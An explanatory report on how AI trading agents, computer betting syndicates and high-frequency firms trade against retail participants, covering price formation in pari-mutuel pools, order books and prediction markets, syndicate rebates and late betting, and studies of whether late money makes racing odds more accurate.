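# Rules for AI agents that trade in markets shared with people

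## What are AI trading agents, and how do they come to trade against people?

An AI trading agent is AI-based software that decides on and places trades or bets with little or no human approval of each one. Its owner gives it money and a goal. The agent then gathers information, estimates what something is worth and places the order. Such agents are new to retail participants, meaning ordinary people who trade or bet with their own money and no special access. Adoni (2026) noted in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* in August 2026 that brokers had started connecting agents to their platforms only six months earlier.

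Machines that trade against people are much older than AI agents. Computer betting syndicates bet in horse-racing pools alongside the public, and high-frequency trading firms, which react within milliseconds or less, trade on the exchanges where people buy shares. Anyone who writes rules for AI agents has to draw on this history, which shows that a single order from a machine with good information can both make a price more accurate and take money from a slower participant. How a regulator or racetrack should respond depends on how the market sets its prices, who bears the loss, and what the software does.

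### What counts as an agent

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of these systems, sets four conditions for an "autonomous financial agent". The agent must hold assets or payment credentials over time, plan and execute transactions independently, need no human approval for each one, and deal with outside systems such as exchanges. The definition excludes chatbots that advise but cannot trade, bots that follow fixed rules, and tools that wait for a person to confirm. It also covers only software built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. That limit seems too narrow for this report, since a program that has learned to trade by trial and error raises the same problems for a market.

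Three features do most of the sorting.

| | Who sets the goal? | Who approves each trade? | Does its behaviour change through learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory chatbot | The user | The user, who also places it | Possibly, but it cannot trade |
| Fixed algorithm | A person, who also writes the rule | Nobody, within preset limits | No, until a programmer rewrites it |
| AI trading agent | A person, who leaves the method to the agent | Usually nobody | Often, through retraining, stored memory or both |

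A person sets the ultimate goal in every row, but the rows differ in how much of the method that person also specifies. Someone writing a fixed algorithm might tell it to "sell 1,000 shares in equal parts over the next hour". An agent's owner might tell it to "grow this account, and never risk more than a tenth of it", and leave it to choose what to buy and when. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) describes this as the third generation of financial automation: firms first automated rules, then predictions, and now the whole chain from information to order.

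Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of human approval. At the first, the software only advises, and the user takes every action. At the second, it executes pre-approved types of transaction. At the third, people review its decisions only periodically, and at the fourth, it runs a portfolio under high-level goals alone. One product can offer more than one level. According to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), customers of the US broker Robinhood can review what an agent is about to do or let it trade without confirmation. By the definition above, the same software becomes an AI trading agent when the customer turns confirmation off.

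Learning is the loosest of the three tests, because an agent that never learned anything after its launch would still count if it chose its own trades. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that keep a memory and adapt continuously as market conditions change, so an agent may behave differently next month even if nobody has changed its instructions. This matters to rule-makers because an agent's past test results become weaker evidence of how it will behave as it adapts.

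Official definitions divide these systems differently. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial trading, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer determines such things as the timing, price or quantity of an order "with limited or no human intervention", according to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*. This covers both fixed algorithms and AI agents. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, has a category of "trade execution agents", which Ruppert (2026), in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, describes as autonomous systems that generate strategies and execute transactions under "varying levels of human oversight". That category includes some tools that need human approval. Two surveys of "AI agents in trading" may therefore cover quite different systems.

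### How a price forms in three kinds of market

In a pari-mutuel pool, the usual form of betting at US racetracks, the operator collects all the bets on a race, keeps a share (the takeout) and divides the rest among those who backed the winner. The odds come from how bettors have spread their money rather than from a quoted price, and they keep moving until betting closes. Suppose bettors stake $500 on horse A, $300 on B and $200 on C, and the takeout is 20%. The remaining $800 would pay $1.60 for each dollar on A, $2.67 on B or $4.00 on C. Just before the start, a machine adds $50 on C. This raises the pool after takeout to $840 and the bets on C to $250, so C now pays only $3.36. Someone who put $10 on C and expected $40 will collect $33.60 if C wins.

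Bettors in a pool always lose the takeout as a group, so one bettor's profit has to come from other bettors' stakes. The exception is a bettor who gets part of the takeout back as a rebate, as some large syndicates do.

A stock exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. Suppose the highest offer to buy a share is $9.98, while sellers offer 100 shares at $10.02 and another 300 at $10.04. The four-cent gap between the best buying and selling prices is the bid-ask spread. A person who wants 200 shares immediately pays $10.02 for the first hundred and $10.04 for the second, which raises the best selling price to $10.04. Unlike the bettor on horse C, this buyer knows the price as soon as the trade happens.

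Whether the buyer's gain is the seller's loss depends on how gains and losses are measured. If good news lifts the shares to $10.50 a minute later, the seller has missed out on exactly what the buyer has made. Harris (2015), in *Trading and Electronic Markets*, calls investing a zero-sum game when investors measure themselves against the market index, and a negative-sum game once they count their trading costs. But he also notes that people trade to move money to a later or earlier part of their lives, and that firms trade to pass on risks, neither of which requires beating anyone. A seller who needed the cash for a house can be content with the trade, and shareholders as a group can earn a return over the years from the companies they own.

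Prediction markets trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens. Major platforms now use order books too, according to *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026), but the contracts come in pairs. In an example from Polymarket's *How Are Prices Calculated*, one trader offers $0.60 for Yes and another offers $0.40 for No, and the platform turns their combined dollar into one Yes share and one No share. People commonly read a Yes price of $0.60 as a 60% chance that the event will happen. If it happens, the No buyer loses 40 cents to the Yes buyer; otherwise, the Yes buyer loses 60 cents to the No buyer. Before fees, trading gains and losses cancel exactly. A farmer who buys Yes on a drought as insurance may still get something worth the price, but two traders who are both in it for profit get no other benefit from the trade.

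### Better prices and worse returns in one trade

Price efficiency is how closely prices or odds match the true value or probability, given the information available. Liquidity is how easily someone can trade a useful amount at once without moving the price much. A narrow spread is one sign of it. In an order book, liquidity comes from traders who leave offers standing. These traders risk adverse selection, which is the loss they take when the person who accepts their offer knows something they do not.

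Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, proved that this risk is enough to create a spread, even for a dealer who has no costs and makes no profit. *The Privacy Subsidy in Glosten-Milgrom* (2026) gives a simple version as a formula. When the dealer can see without error whether an order is to buy or to sell,

spread = μ × Δ

where μ is the fraction of traders who know the true value and Δ is the distance between the highest and lowest possible values.

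Suppose a dealer trades a contract that is equally likely to be worth $1 or nothing. One trader in five knows which, and the rest buy or sell at random. The spread is 0.2 × $1, or 20 cents, so the dealer buys at $0.40 and sells at $0.60. The selling price depends on who is likely to be buying. If the contract is worth $1, all the informed traders and half of the others buy, making up 60% of arrivals. If it is worth nothing, only half of the uninformed traders buy, or 40% of arrivals. When a buy order arrives, there is therefore a 60% chance that the contract is worth $1, so the dealer breaks even by selling at $0.60.

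Over 100 trades, the 20 informed traders gain 40 cents each, or $8 in all. The 80 others lose an average of 10 cents each, also $8. They are right half the time, so their losses don't come from bad choices. Harris writes that uninformed traders lose "simply because they trade". Each order also adds information to the price. One purchase raises the dealer's estimate from 50 to 60 cents, and Glosten and Milgrom showed that the dealer's estimate and the insiders' tend to converge as trading goes on.

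If two traders in five are informed, the dealer buys at $0.30 and sells at $0.70. An uninformed trader then loses 20 cents a trade, twice as much as before, and a single purchase moves the estimate to 70 cents. With a larger share of informed traders, the price reflects their information faster, but uninformed traders lose more.

Something similar happens in a pool, even though it has no dealer. Suppose that horse C's true chance of winning was one in three. The machine's $50 bet made the odds more accurate by raising C's share of the pool from 20% to about 24%. The bet had an expected return of $1.12 on the dollar, and it raised the other bettors' expected loss on their $1,000 from $200 to $216. For the people who had spotted the same bargain first and already backed C, the expected loss rose by more than that $16. Backers of A and B were slightly better off than before, because the machine's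 money adds to their winnings when C loses.

In prediction markets, the informed party may be the one who posts the offer. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) examined 738,393 trades in Polymarket's five-minute bets on the price of bitcoin, over about 24 hours. Market makers, the accounts that kept offers open for others to take, finished $45,300 ahead, while retail accounts finished $66,700 behind. Persistent makers received 91.4% of their profit when the bets settled. They earned it mostly by holding the winning side, and very little of it by buying low and selling high beforehand. Adverse selection usually hurts the trader who posts the offer, but here it hurt the one who accepted it. One day of one kind of bet is a small sample, though the paper cites a study that found the same split across Polymarket as a whole. The paper classified accounts by how they quote, which does not reveal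 how many were machines.

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, argued that a market cannot keep prices accurate while entirely eliminating the transfer to informed traders. If prices already reflected everything, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do any, and prices would stop reflecting it. In that sense, the transfer pays informed traders for keeping prices accurate. In their model, cheaper information makes prices more informative, and the advantage of the informed shrinks as more traders join them. That would be good news if AI makes research cheap for everyone. But the model assumes that all traders start out alike and can buy the same information at the same cost, which is unlikely to hold for a retail trader and a firm with its own data feeds.

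The value of the extra accuracy also varies widely. Harris points out that nobody decides where to invest capital in milliseconds, although he thinks a liquid market makes new share issues more attractive. It is even harder to name anyone other than bettors who needs better odds on an ordinary weekday horse race.

### Four possible harms

Complaints about machine traders often run together four harms that call for different evidence.

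The most direct harm is worse returns for people. The useful comparison is between what retail participants lose to machines and what they would have lost to whoever would otherwise have taken the other side of the trade. On a stock exchange, that might have been a human dealer with a wider spread. Showing that machines win is not enough, because someone always wins in a zero-sum market.

People may also stop trading. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, when informed traders are too numerous or too well informed, and the others are free to leave, no pair of buying and selling prices lets the dealer break even, and trading stops. The closure then sustains itself, because without trades no information reaches the price. If the uninformed traders have to trade at any price, the market stays open at their expense. A racing fan with other ways to spend a Saturday is closer to the first case than a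 pension fund that must invest this month's contributions. Falling participation is easy to measure but hard to attribute to machines, because people give up a pastime for many reasons.

Unfair access is a complaint about the venue more than the trader. Harris writes that exchanges earn substantial profits by selling high-speed data feeds to high-frequency firms, often to the disadvantage of traders with slower access. Through these sales, the exchange takes a share of what the fast firms make from other customers' orders. Racetracks and betting platforms that pay rebates to syndicates face a similar complaint. Better prices do not resolve it, because the objection is that the venue sells one customer an advantage over another. Harris says that whether this is fair depends on the observer's values, and notes that some traders have always had better access than others.

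Instability and manipulation make prices less accurate, so the usual defence of informed trading, that it makes prices more accurate, does not apply to them. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. High-frequency firms amplified the fall as liquidity disappeared, but did not start it, according to research summarised by Aldridge (2026) in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*. A manipulator deliberately pushes a price away from its true value.

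### The two longest records

Racing syndicates and high-frequency firms provide the longest records of machines trading against people on a large scale. Every racing bet settles within minutes on a public result, so researchers can calculate what each group of bettors won or lost. In the stock market, Aldridge recounts that high-frequency firms had taken over market making on most venues by the late 2000s, and electronic exchanges keep complete records of the orders they receive. In both cases, people had years to complain, and operators and regulators had years to try remedies.

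Neither record consists mainly of AI agents in the present sense. A syndicate's staff model the races and decide how to bet on the model's output, and software then submits the bets in bulk. Harris writes that high-frequency programs "do only what they are instructed to do", although he adds that firms often train them with machine learning. Even recent professional systems fall short of being agents. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), describes the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading, but FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by an industry standards body, finds that the AI is most often a small module that forecasts a price or recommends a venue inside a larger system, under human supervision. As of February 2026, the practitioners did not understand generative AI to be trading directly in wholesale markets.

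Much of the older evidence should still apply to AI agents. A person who sells a share just before good news loses the same amount whether the buyer is a fixed-rule program or a language model. The comparison is limited, though, because retail participants can run their own AI agents, whereas hardly any could run a high-frequency firm, and because many agents may depend on the same few models. Aldridge, whose company develops a design for a trading venue, recalls a 1993 experiment in which programs that bid at random, barred only from loss-making trades, came close to human traders in the share of possible gains they realised. Good market rules can evidently make up for foolish traders, but this argument depends on the traders' mistakes being independent. Agents that run on one model may all make the same mistake at once. Syndicates and high-frequency firms build their own systems and guard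 them closely, so their history is a poor guide to a market where thousands of accounts rent the same model.

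## How do betting syndicates profit from rebates and late bets?

A successful computer syndicate in US racing often loses about eight cents of each dollar it bets, but still profits because its rebate is larger than the loss. Losing so little takes skill, since the average bettor loses about 20 cents. The syndicate also bets late, when it can best forecast the final odds and other people have no time to react.

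### From a race card to a bet

A syndicate first estimates each horse's chance of winning. In *Searching for Positive Returns at the Track*, Bolton and Chapman (1986) fitted a multinomial logit model to the results of 200 races. The model scores each horse using a weighted sum of variables describing the horse, its jockey and the race. The horse's estimated chance is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the horses in the race, so the chances add up to one.

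People at the track notice things that such a model misses, such as a horse sweating before the start. Benter (2008), in *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*, a report from a Hong Kong syndicate that first appeared in 1994, therefore combined the model's estimates with the public's:

cᵢ = exp(α ln fᵢ + β ln pᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(α ln fⱼ + β ln pⱼ)

Here fᵢ is the model's estimate of horse i's chance, pᵢ is the chance implied by the public odds, and cᵢ is the combined estimate. The sum in the denominator runs over every horse in the race. The weights α and β come from past races and set how much each source counts. The formula raises each estimate to a power, multiplies the two, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

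In the three-horse pool from the previous section, bettors had put 50% of the money on A, 30% on B and 20% on C. Suppose a syndicate's model gives the horses chances of 40%, 20% and 40%, and the syndicate combines these with the public's estimates, giving each a weight of one half. The combined chances are then about 46%, 25% and 29%. Horse C pays $4.00 for each dollar, so a $1 bet on it is worth $1.60 using the model's chances alone, but $1.16 using the combined chances. The correction matters because a syndicate bets where its model disagrees with the public, which is also where the model is most likely to have missed something.

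The $4.00 is only a provisional price. *Parimutuel betting markets* (Ziemba, 2020), a survey of the research, notes that the pools record over half of the money only after the race has started. A syndicate therefore has to forecast where late money from other bettors, including rival syndicates, will go.

It then decides how much to bet. Ziemba writes that professionals widely use the Kelly criterion, which maximises the expected logarithm of the bettor's wealth. For a single bet at a fixed price, the rule is to stake this fraction of the bankroll:

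(c × D − 1) / (D − 1)

where D is the payout per dollar, including the stake. For horse C that gives 0.16 / 3, or about 5%. In a pool, however, the syndicate's own bet lowers the payout. In a $1,000 pool with a 20% takeout, the bet on C with the highest expected profit is only about $20, which cuts the payout to $3.71. Any bet above about $42 would lose money on average. This is why syndicates want large pools, and why a small track feels their bets more.

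### Six bets a second

To win a superfecta, a bettor must name the first four finishers in exact order. With ten runners there are 5,040 possible orders, each with its own chance and likely payout. Software can estimate both for every order and pick out hundreds of bets that look underpriced, but it has to submit them in the last few seconds before betting closes. At six bets a second, betting on every order would take 14 minutes.

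US racing contracts use betting speed to define computer-assisted wagering (CAW). Scott Daruty, president of Elite Turf Club, the largest platform for such customers in California, described the usual terms in an interview, BloodHorse's *Elite Turf Club President on Computer-Assisted Wagering*. A CAW customer receives data electronically from the tote, the system that adds up the bets and calculates the odds. The customer uses a computer to help form bets from this data, sends the bets in batches, and submits more than six a second. Daruty said that any customer with an online betting account can now do the first three, so only the speed distinguishes a CAW player.

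Customers who cross the threshold have to accept several conditions:

- The platform vets them, with background checks at the start and afterwards, and verifies the source of their money.
- All their bets carry a separate code, so that tracks can follow each player's betting.
- They can never cancel a bet. Otherwise a player could place a large bet to mislead everyone about the odds, then withdraw it just before the close.
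- Elite's customers also have to build their own software connection to the tote, because Elite has no website or app for placing bets.

Elite accepts only individuals or companies with one owner. A player may still employ dozens of people, including mathematicians, according to *Computer Assisted Wagering: Anatomy Of A Deal*, a 2024 investigation by Thoroughbred Daily News.

Sources disagree about whether these customers also get better information. The Kentucky racetrack Keeneland says in *Our Commitment to the Wagering Experience* that they receive the same data as the public and only process it faster. BloodHorse's *Balance Between CAW, Retail Market Sought in California*, a report on a state racing board meeting in June 2024, says they have access to the tote that most of the public lacks. Daruty responds that the major betting platforms now let ordinary customers feed the data into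 a spreadsheet or program and bet automatically, but he concedes that most people, himself included, don't have the expertise.

An AI agent could supply that expertise. Under the contracts Daruty describes, a retail customer whose agent sent seven bets a second would become a CAW player and face all the checks that follow, but one whose agent sent five would not, however good its forecasts were. The definition is based on speed, which made sense when only well-funded teams could automate their betting.

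### Where the rebate comes from

A syndicate places its bets through a platform, which pays a host fee to the track for each dollar its customers bet into the track's pools. The platform keeps the rest of the takeout and competes for large customers by handing most of it back. So

rebate = takeout − host fee − other costs

where the other costs include tote charges and the platform's own cut. In the example that Thoroughbred Daily News gives, the takeout averages 20% across the pools and fees come to 7%, so the rebate can be as much as 13%. Experts told the publication that the best CAW players consistently get back about 92 cents for each dollar they bet. With 13 cents of rebate they have $1.05, a profit of 5%.

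The same article reports that one customer, known only as Elite 17, bet more than $650 million on US races through Elite in 2023. A 5% margin on that would be about $33 million. Some players may have higher margins. Betting records the publication obtained show that Elite's players can average a return of over 105 cents per dollar bet before any rebate, so rebates are not every syndicate's only source of profit.

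The 13% is a maximum, and platforms have not always passed on that much. In an example from Ziemba, a win bet has a takeout of 15%, which the track, the platform and the bettor split equally. Daruty told the California board that Elite makes "a percent or a fraction of a percent" on each bet.

Rebates are largest on the bets with the highest takeout, provided host fees do not rise as well. Marshall Gramm, an economics professor and professional gambler, explained this pattern in Thoroughbred Daily News' *Computer Assisted Wagering: Different Worlds, Different Fixes*. The New York Racing Association (NYRA), which runs the state's main thoroughbred tracks, takes 24% of superfecta bets. Gramm said syndicates often get a 17% rebate, so they pay about 7% instead of the 24% a casual player pays.

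A rebate lowers the return a bettor needs to break even. The average superfecta bettor gets back 76 cents for each dollar bet. A casual player without a rebate needs to get back the full dollar, which is 32% more than average. A syndicate with a 17-cent rebate needs only 83 cents, or 9% more than average.

| Bet | Takeout | Host fee and other costs | Rebate | Needed to break even without a rebate | Needed with it |
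|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average across pools, Thoroughbred Daily News' example | 20% | 7% | Up to 13% | 25% better than average | 9% |
| NYRA superfecta, Gramm's figures | 24% | About 7% | 17% | 32% | 9% |
| Santa Anita win bet, 2025 | 15.43% | 11.75%, plus tote and platform costs | Below 3.7% | 18% | At least 14% |

Santa Anita, a California track, charges CAW platforms a host fee of 11.75% on win bets and 8.75% on most others. Daruty said the higher fee leaves no material rebate on win bets. In the year to June 2025, CAW players supplied 22.9% of the money across all the track's pools but only 11.2% of the money in the win pool. The higher fee probably explains much of the gap, but Gramm says syndicates also have reason to prefer complicated bets, because their software's advantage over a person grows with the number of combinations.

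A rebate also leads a syndicate to bet more. In the $1,000 pool above, a 13% rebate raises the most profitable bet on horse C from about $20 to $41, and the payout falls to $3.46 instead of $3.71. At that size, the syndicate expects to almost exactly break even on the bet itself, and nearly all its profit comes from the rebate. Rebates can even make a slightly overpriced horse worth betting on. The odds then move further than the syndicate's information alone would move them.

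Some tracks have made private deals that go beyond a standard fee. In 2023 Elite 17, one of Elite's customers, made a large payment to Del Mar, another California track, at the start of the track's season. In return, it paid a host fee of almost half what Elite's other customers paid, according to Thoroughbred Daily News. Counting the payment, its overall rate was only about one percentage point lower. But after making the payment, it owed only the much lower fee on each further dollar it bet, which gave it a strong reason to bet more. Elite 17 accounted for nearly 47% of Elite's handle (the total amount bet) at Del Mar that year. Bill Nader, who heads the group that represents California's racehorse owners, said that with hindsight it had been "the wrong deal for over 10 years".

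### A late bet and the odds on the screen

A hypothetical win pool holds $100,000 and has a 16% takeout, the rate at Keeneland. Bettors have put $14,000 on one horse, so each dollar on it would pay $6.00 ($84,000 / $14,000), or odds of 5-1. Seconds before the close, a syndicate bets another $13,160 on the horse. The pool after takeout rises to about $95,050 and the money on the horse to $27,160, so each dollar now pays only $3.50, or 5-2. Someone with $100 on the horse who expected to collect $600 will collect $350 if the horse wins.

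The late bet was less than 12% of the final pool, but it halved the winners' profit because it nearly doubled the money on that one horse. Backers of the other horses gained, as in the three-horse pool. A rival with $20,000 bet on it would have paid $4.20 before the late bet and $4.75 after.

Suppose the horse's true chance of winning was 27%. At 5-1, a $1 bet on it would return $1.62 on average. At 5-2, it returns about 94 cents. The person who found the horse early now holds a losing bet, and had no chance to cancel or reduce it after seeing the new price. The syndicate gets the same payout, but if its platform's costs are 7%, it also gets a rebate of 9 cents, giving it a profit of more than 3%.

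A syndicate has good reasons to bet late. An early bet would reveal its opinion, and others could follow it and lower the payout further. Waiting also lets it base its forecast on more of the public's bets. However, it cannot see what rival syndicates are about to bet, and several that pick the same horse may together bet more on it than any of them would have chosen. Daruty says that late odds changes frustrate CAW players too.

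The new odds often appear only after the race has started, because the tote collects bets from many sites and recalculates the odds at intervals. Daruty said that one tote company, AmTote, updates every 10 seconds as a race approaches, while others still send their data every 30 seconds. If a 30-second update comes 10 seconds before the start and the syndicate bets 5 seconds later, the next update will come 20 seconds into the race. It will then look as though someone bet after seeing the start, even though the bet was on time. Keeneland updates its odds every 5 seconds in the last two minutes, but warns that the outlet showing the race may update more slowly.

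Bettors have seen odds change much as they do in this example. Dan Liebman, a former racing journalist, wrote in Thoroughbred Daily News about his $200 win bet at Keeneland on a horse called For the Flag. The odds were 6-1 when the gates opened, 3-1 as the field entered the first turn and 5-2 as it left. The horse won, and his bet returned $798 instead of the $1,400 it would have returned at 6-1. *Keeneland Proactively Addresses Late Odds Shift*, an article by the Thoroughbred Idea Foundation, a racing think tank, describes another horse at the track whose odds fell from 10-1 at the start to 5-1 on the next screen shown.

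Such changes lead people to suspect cheating, with some reason. The think tank notes that in 2002 an employee of a tote company altered bets and claimed the only winning tickets in a Breeders' Cup pool. Daruty said that pools now close at the same moment for every betting site, and that if human error left one open, it would be open to everybody. That would prevent syndicates from having special late access, but it would not help a bettor who cannot see the final price.

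A bettor can't tell from the screen whose money moved the odds. At Santa Anita, computer-assisted wagering (CAW) players supplied an average of 30% of the money bet in the last 60 seconds in the year to June 2025, according to BloodHorse's interview. Daruty concluded that they contribute to late changes but are not the only cause, and large changes continued after a cut-off drove nearly all of them out of the track's win pool. Still, the 30% figure may understate their effect, because syndicates tend to concentrate their money on the horses that look mispriced. The same money would leave the odds unchanged if it were spread across the field in the same proportions as earlier bets.

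### Who owns the platforms

The companies that run some of the largest US tracks also own the tote companies, the sites where the public bets, and the platforms that serve syndicates.

| Track owner | Syndicate platform | Tote company | Retail platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stronach Group | Elite Turf Club (80%) | AmTote | XpressBet |
| NYRA | Elite Turf Club (20%) | United Tote (49%) | NYRA Bets |
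| Churchill Downs | Velocity | United Tote (51%) | TwinSpires |

A NYRA subsidiary bought the stake in United Tote from Churchill Downs in April 2024, according to Churchill Downs' annual report to US securities regulators for 2025 (*Form 10-K*).

This gives track owners a conflict of interest, because they profit when syndicates bet more. They also set the host fees, decide which pools syndicates may enter, and run the systems that process everyone's bets. Daruty has been president of both Elite, which pays host fees, and Monarch Content Management, the Stronach company that handles the group's race signals. He told the California board that host fees are "the dials we turn" to keep CAW betting at a healthy level for the pools.

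Owning the platform probably adds less to a track's financial incentive than it first appears. On $1 million of win bets at Santa Anita, the host fee is $117,500, which the track splits with the state's horse owners, who receive their share as prize money. If Elite kept half a percent of the bets, it would earn $5,000. A track would therefore want syndicates' business even if somebody else owned the platform.

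The greater problem is that the people who know the most about syndicates have a stake in their success. Daruty argues that ownership has made the business easier to supervise, because CAW players used to bet through many outlets and nobody could track them individually. Tracks certainly have more information than before, but little of it is public. California's racing board stopped publishing individual players' betting totals in 2022, and Thoroughbred Daily News relied partly on betting records it had obtained to describe the Del Mar deal. The Thoroughbred Idea Foundation points out that even the body that investigates suspicious betting belongs to a consortium of racetracks. Daruty said he saw no need for more independent oversight but would not object to it.

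Seven horseplayers have brought a racketeering suit against Churchill Downs, NYRA and other defendants in federal court in New York, as Conneller (2026) reported in *Churchill Downs, NYRA Fight ‘Rigged’ Horse Betting Pools RICO Lawsuit*. They allege that rebates and technical advantages have created a two-tier system in betting pools that are supposed to be neutral. In September 2026 the defendants asked the judge to dismiss the suit. They argue that the bettors cannot show that the alleged system caused them any identifiable financial loss.

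## Do the syndicates make odds more accurate, and what do other bettors lose?

Money that arrives just before betting closes makes racing odds more accurate, and computer syndicates now supply much of it. Other bettors pay for this, probably losing two or three cents more of each dollar they bet, on average across US pools, than they would if nobody had an edge. The extra loss may be several times larger in the complicated bets that syndicates prefer.

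### Late bettors know more

Even before computer syndicates became common, researchers noticed that late bettors were better informed. In *Racetrack Betting and Informed Behavior*, first published in 1982, Asch, Malkiel and Quandt (2008) studied races at Atlantic City, New Jersey. They compared the odds eight minutes before the close, five minutes before it and at the end, and worked out the odds that the late money alone would have produced. Those late-money odds predicted the order of finish at least as well as the final odds did. They concluded that an "informed" class of bettors existed.

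Gramm and McKinney (2009), in *The effect of late money on betting market efficiency*, used a narrower window. For 1,644 US races, they divided each horse's final share of the pool by its share at the last update before the start, so a ratio above one means that late bettors favoured the horse. Almost 40% of all the money arrived in the last minute. Horses with higher ratios gave better returns, even after allowing for their final odds. The late bettors were right on average, and the odds had not moved far enough to remove their advantage.

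The largest test covers all 14,854 Australian thoroughbred races in 2006. In *Late Money and Betting Market Efficiency*, Gramm, McKinney and Parker ranked the horses in each race from favourite to outsider and compared each rank's win rate with the probability implied by its odds.

| Rank in the betting | Actually won | Chance implied at last update | Chance implied by final odds | Average return on $1 |
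|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 32.6% | 29.7% | 31.5% | 88 cents |
| Third | 13.7% | 13.8% | 14.1% | 82 cents |
| Fifth | 7.3% | 8.2% | 7.8% | 80 cents |
| Seventh | 4.2% | 5.0% | 4.4% | 77 cents |
| Tenth | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 66 cents |

Late bets brought the odds closer to the results for all of the top ten ranks except the third. The total gap across the ten ranks shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 3.8, but five ranks still had a statistically significant error. Bets on favourites remained slightly too cheap and bets on outsiders too expensive, which is known as the favourite-longshot bias.

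None of these studies identifies who placed the late bets. Some may have come from insiders at racing stables or from skilled people working alone. The studies also look at simple bets, mostly on the winner, while syndicates prefer bets with many combinations. The studies are good evidence that late bets are informed, but weaker evidence of how much of the improvement in the odds comes from computers.

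Late betting may also be one reason why some of the bias survives. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?*, argue that the bias should be expected when many privately informed bettors act at once just before the close, because none of them can see the others' bets and adjust. Late betting also means that the accuracy of the final odds is of limited use to the public, since nobody can see them before betting. In Australia, a person choosing a horse at the last update saw less accurate odds than the final ones.

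### When syndicates raise the winner's payout

More accurate odds can still help people who never see them in time, because the final odds determine what everyone is paid. Michael Fitzsimons, an executive at the Hong Kong Jockey Club, gave Thoroughbred Daily News the example of the 2023 Cox Plate, a major Australian race won by Romantic Warrior, a Hong Kong champion with a large following there. A winning bet on Romantic Warrior paid $2.80 for each dollar in the World Pool, which combines bets from many countries. Fitzsimons said that without the international syndicates it would have paid "$1.70 or $1.80 at the most". By his account, the syndicates bet against an overbacked favourite, which raised the payout for the horse's fans.

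This is an operator's estimate of a hypothetical, and he gave no calculation, but it is plausible. Bookmakers were offering $3.60 on the same horse, according to The Valley (2023), the racecourse that hosted the race, so even $2.80 was a short price. But syndicates sometimes fail to correct a popular horse's price, or correct it too little. In Romantic Warrior's previous race, in which he finished fourth, his World Pool price shortened from $1.75 to $1.50 while bookmakers' odds lengthened from $1.90 to $2.50, as Cosgriff and Sporle (2023) reported.

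Emmanuelle Malecaze-Doublet, the head of the French betting operator PMU, has made the opposite claim about a different bet, the Quinté+, which is on the first five finishers. She said that ordinary winners of one Quinté+ shared about €640,000 and would have received €1.2 million without large international players. If she is right, those players took nearly half of the payout, or more if their own stakes added much to the pool.

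Both claims could be true, since a syndicate's bets help everyone who backed something else. In Canadian Thoroughbred, David Vivenes, an executive at the Canadian track Woodbine, used this point to defend computer-assisted wagering (CAW), saying that the pool "sort of balances things out". The syndicates' bets may even leave the public better off in a single race, but the effects can't balance out over thousands of races, because successful syndicates back outcomes that win more often than their odds imply.

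### A track that profits from the public's mistakes

Green, Lee and Rothschild (2019) argue in *Parallax and Tax* that US tracks use the morning line to help create the public's errors, which syndicates can then correct. The morning line is a forecast of the odds, which the track publishes before betting begins. It has no formal effect on payouts, but people may use it to judge a horse's chances.

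Their model has two stages. In the simplest version, a race has two outcomes, and the favourite's true chance is 60%. The track announces a forecast of 50% and keeps 20% of the pool. Early bettors believe the forecast and split their money equally, so a winning $1 bet on either outcome would pay $1.60. A dollar bet on the favourite then returns 96 cents on average, and a dollar on the outsider returns 64 cents.

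Well-informed bettors, whom the paper calls arbitrageurs, arrive in the second stage. They know each horse's true chance of winning, and the track offers them a rebate. By the paper's formulas, the track earns the most when the rebate is 12.8 cents per dollar. The arbitrageurs then bet only on the favourite, until its return falls to 87.2 cents per dollar and they exactly break even with the rebate. Their bets total about $11 for every $100 from the early bettors, and they raise the outsider's return to about 71 cents per dollar.

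The arbitrageurs stop at this point because they still pay the track 7.2 cents on each dollar. The favourite's share of the pool has moved from 50% to about 55%, half way to its true chance. Early bettors now get back an average of 79.2 cents per dollar instead of 80. Arbitrageurs compete away their profit in this model, so the track collects the 0.8-cent difference through its fee. If the forecast error were larger, the track could charge arbitrageurs more, and more of the error would remain in the final odds.

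Green and colleagues tested the model on 30,631 races at 30 North American tracks between 2016 and 2018. Bets on horses at final odds of 1-1 returned 85 cents on the dollar, while those at 30-1 returned 63 cents. The morning lines had a similar bias. A forecast of 30-1 implied about a 3% chance of winning, but only 1.1% of horses with that forecast won (83 of 7,869). Horses with a forecast of 1-1 had an implied chance of about 40% and won 56% of the time.

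Tracks with less accurate morning lines also tended to have more biased final odds. A general taste for long odds can't easily explain that, unless the taste varies from track to track. Using only the morning lines, the model predicted average returns on win bets to within 3.8 cents. When the model left out the second-stage arbitrageurs, its average error was 9.1 cents. In one race at Charles Town, West Virginia, the model estimated that arbitrage raised the expected return on two outsiders from 41 cents to 54. Those were still bad bets, but the people who made them could expect to lose less.

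Green and colleagues estimate that arbitrageurs supply as much as 20% of a track's betting income, a 25% increase on what it earns from everyone else. This estimate is much less certain than the figures for returns. They could not observe rebates and had to infer them. When they let the arbitrageurs in their model use information such as the weather and the length of the race, the estimated share of income rose to between 31% and 68%. The model also assumes that arbitrageurs make no profit, which conflicts with the evidence of successful syndicates. These syndicates presumably keep part of the money that the model assigns to tracks.

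The data do not show that tracks mislead people on purpose. Some oddsmakers have described an unwritten rule against forecasts longer than 30-1, and one said he was cautious because he feared an embarrassing error. Whatever the motive, a more accurate morning line would reduce the public's losses without excluding anyone from the pool.

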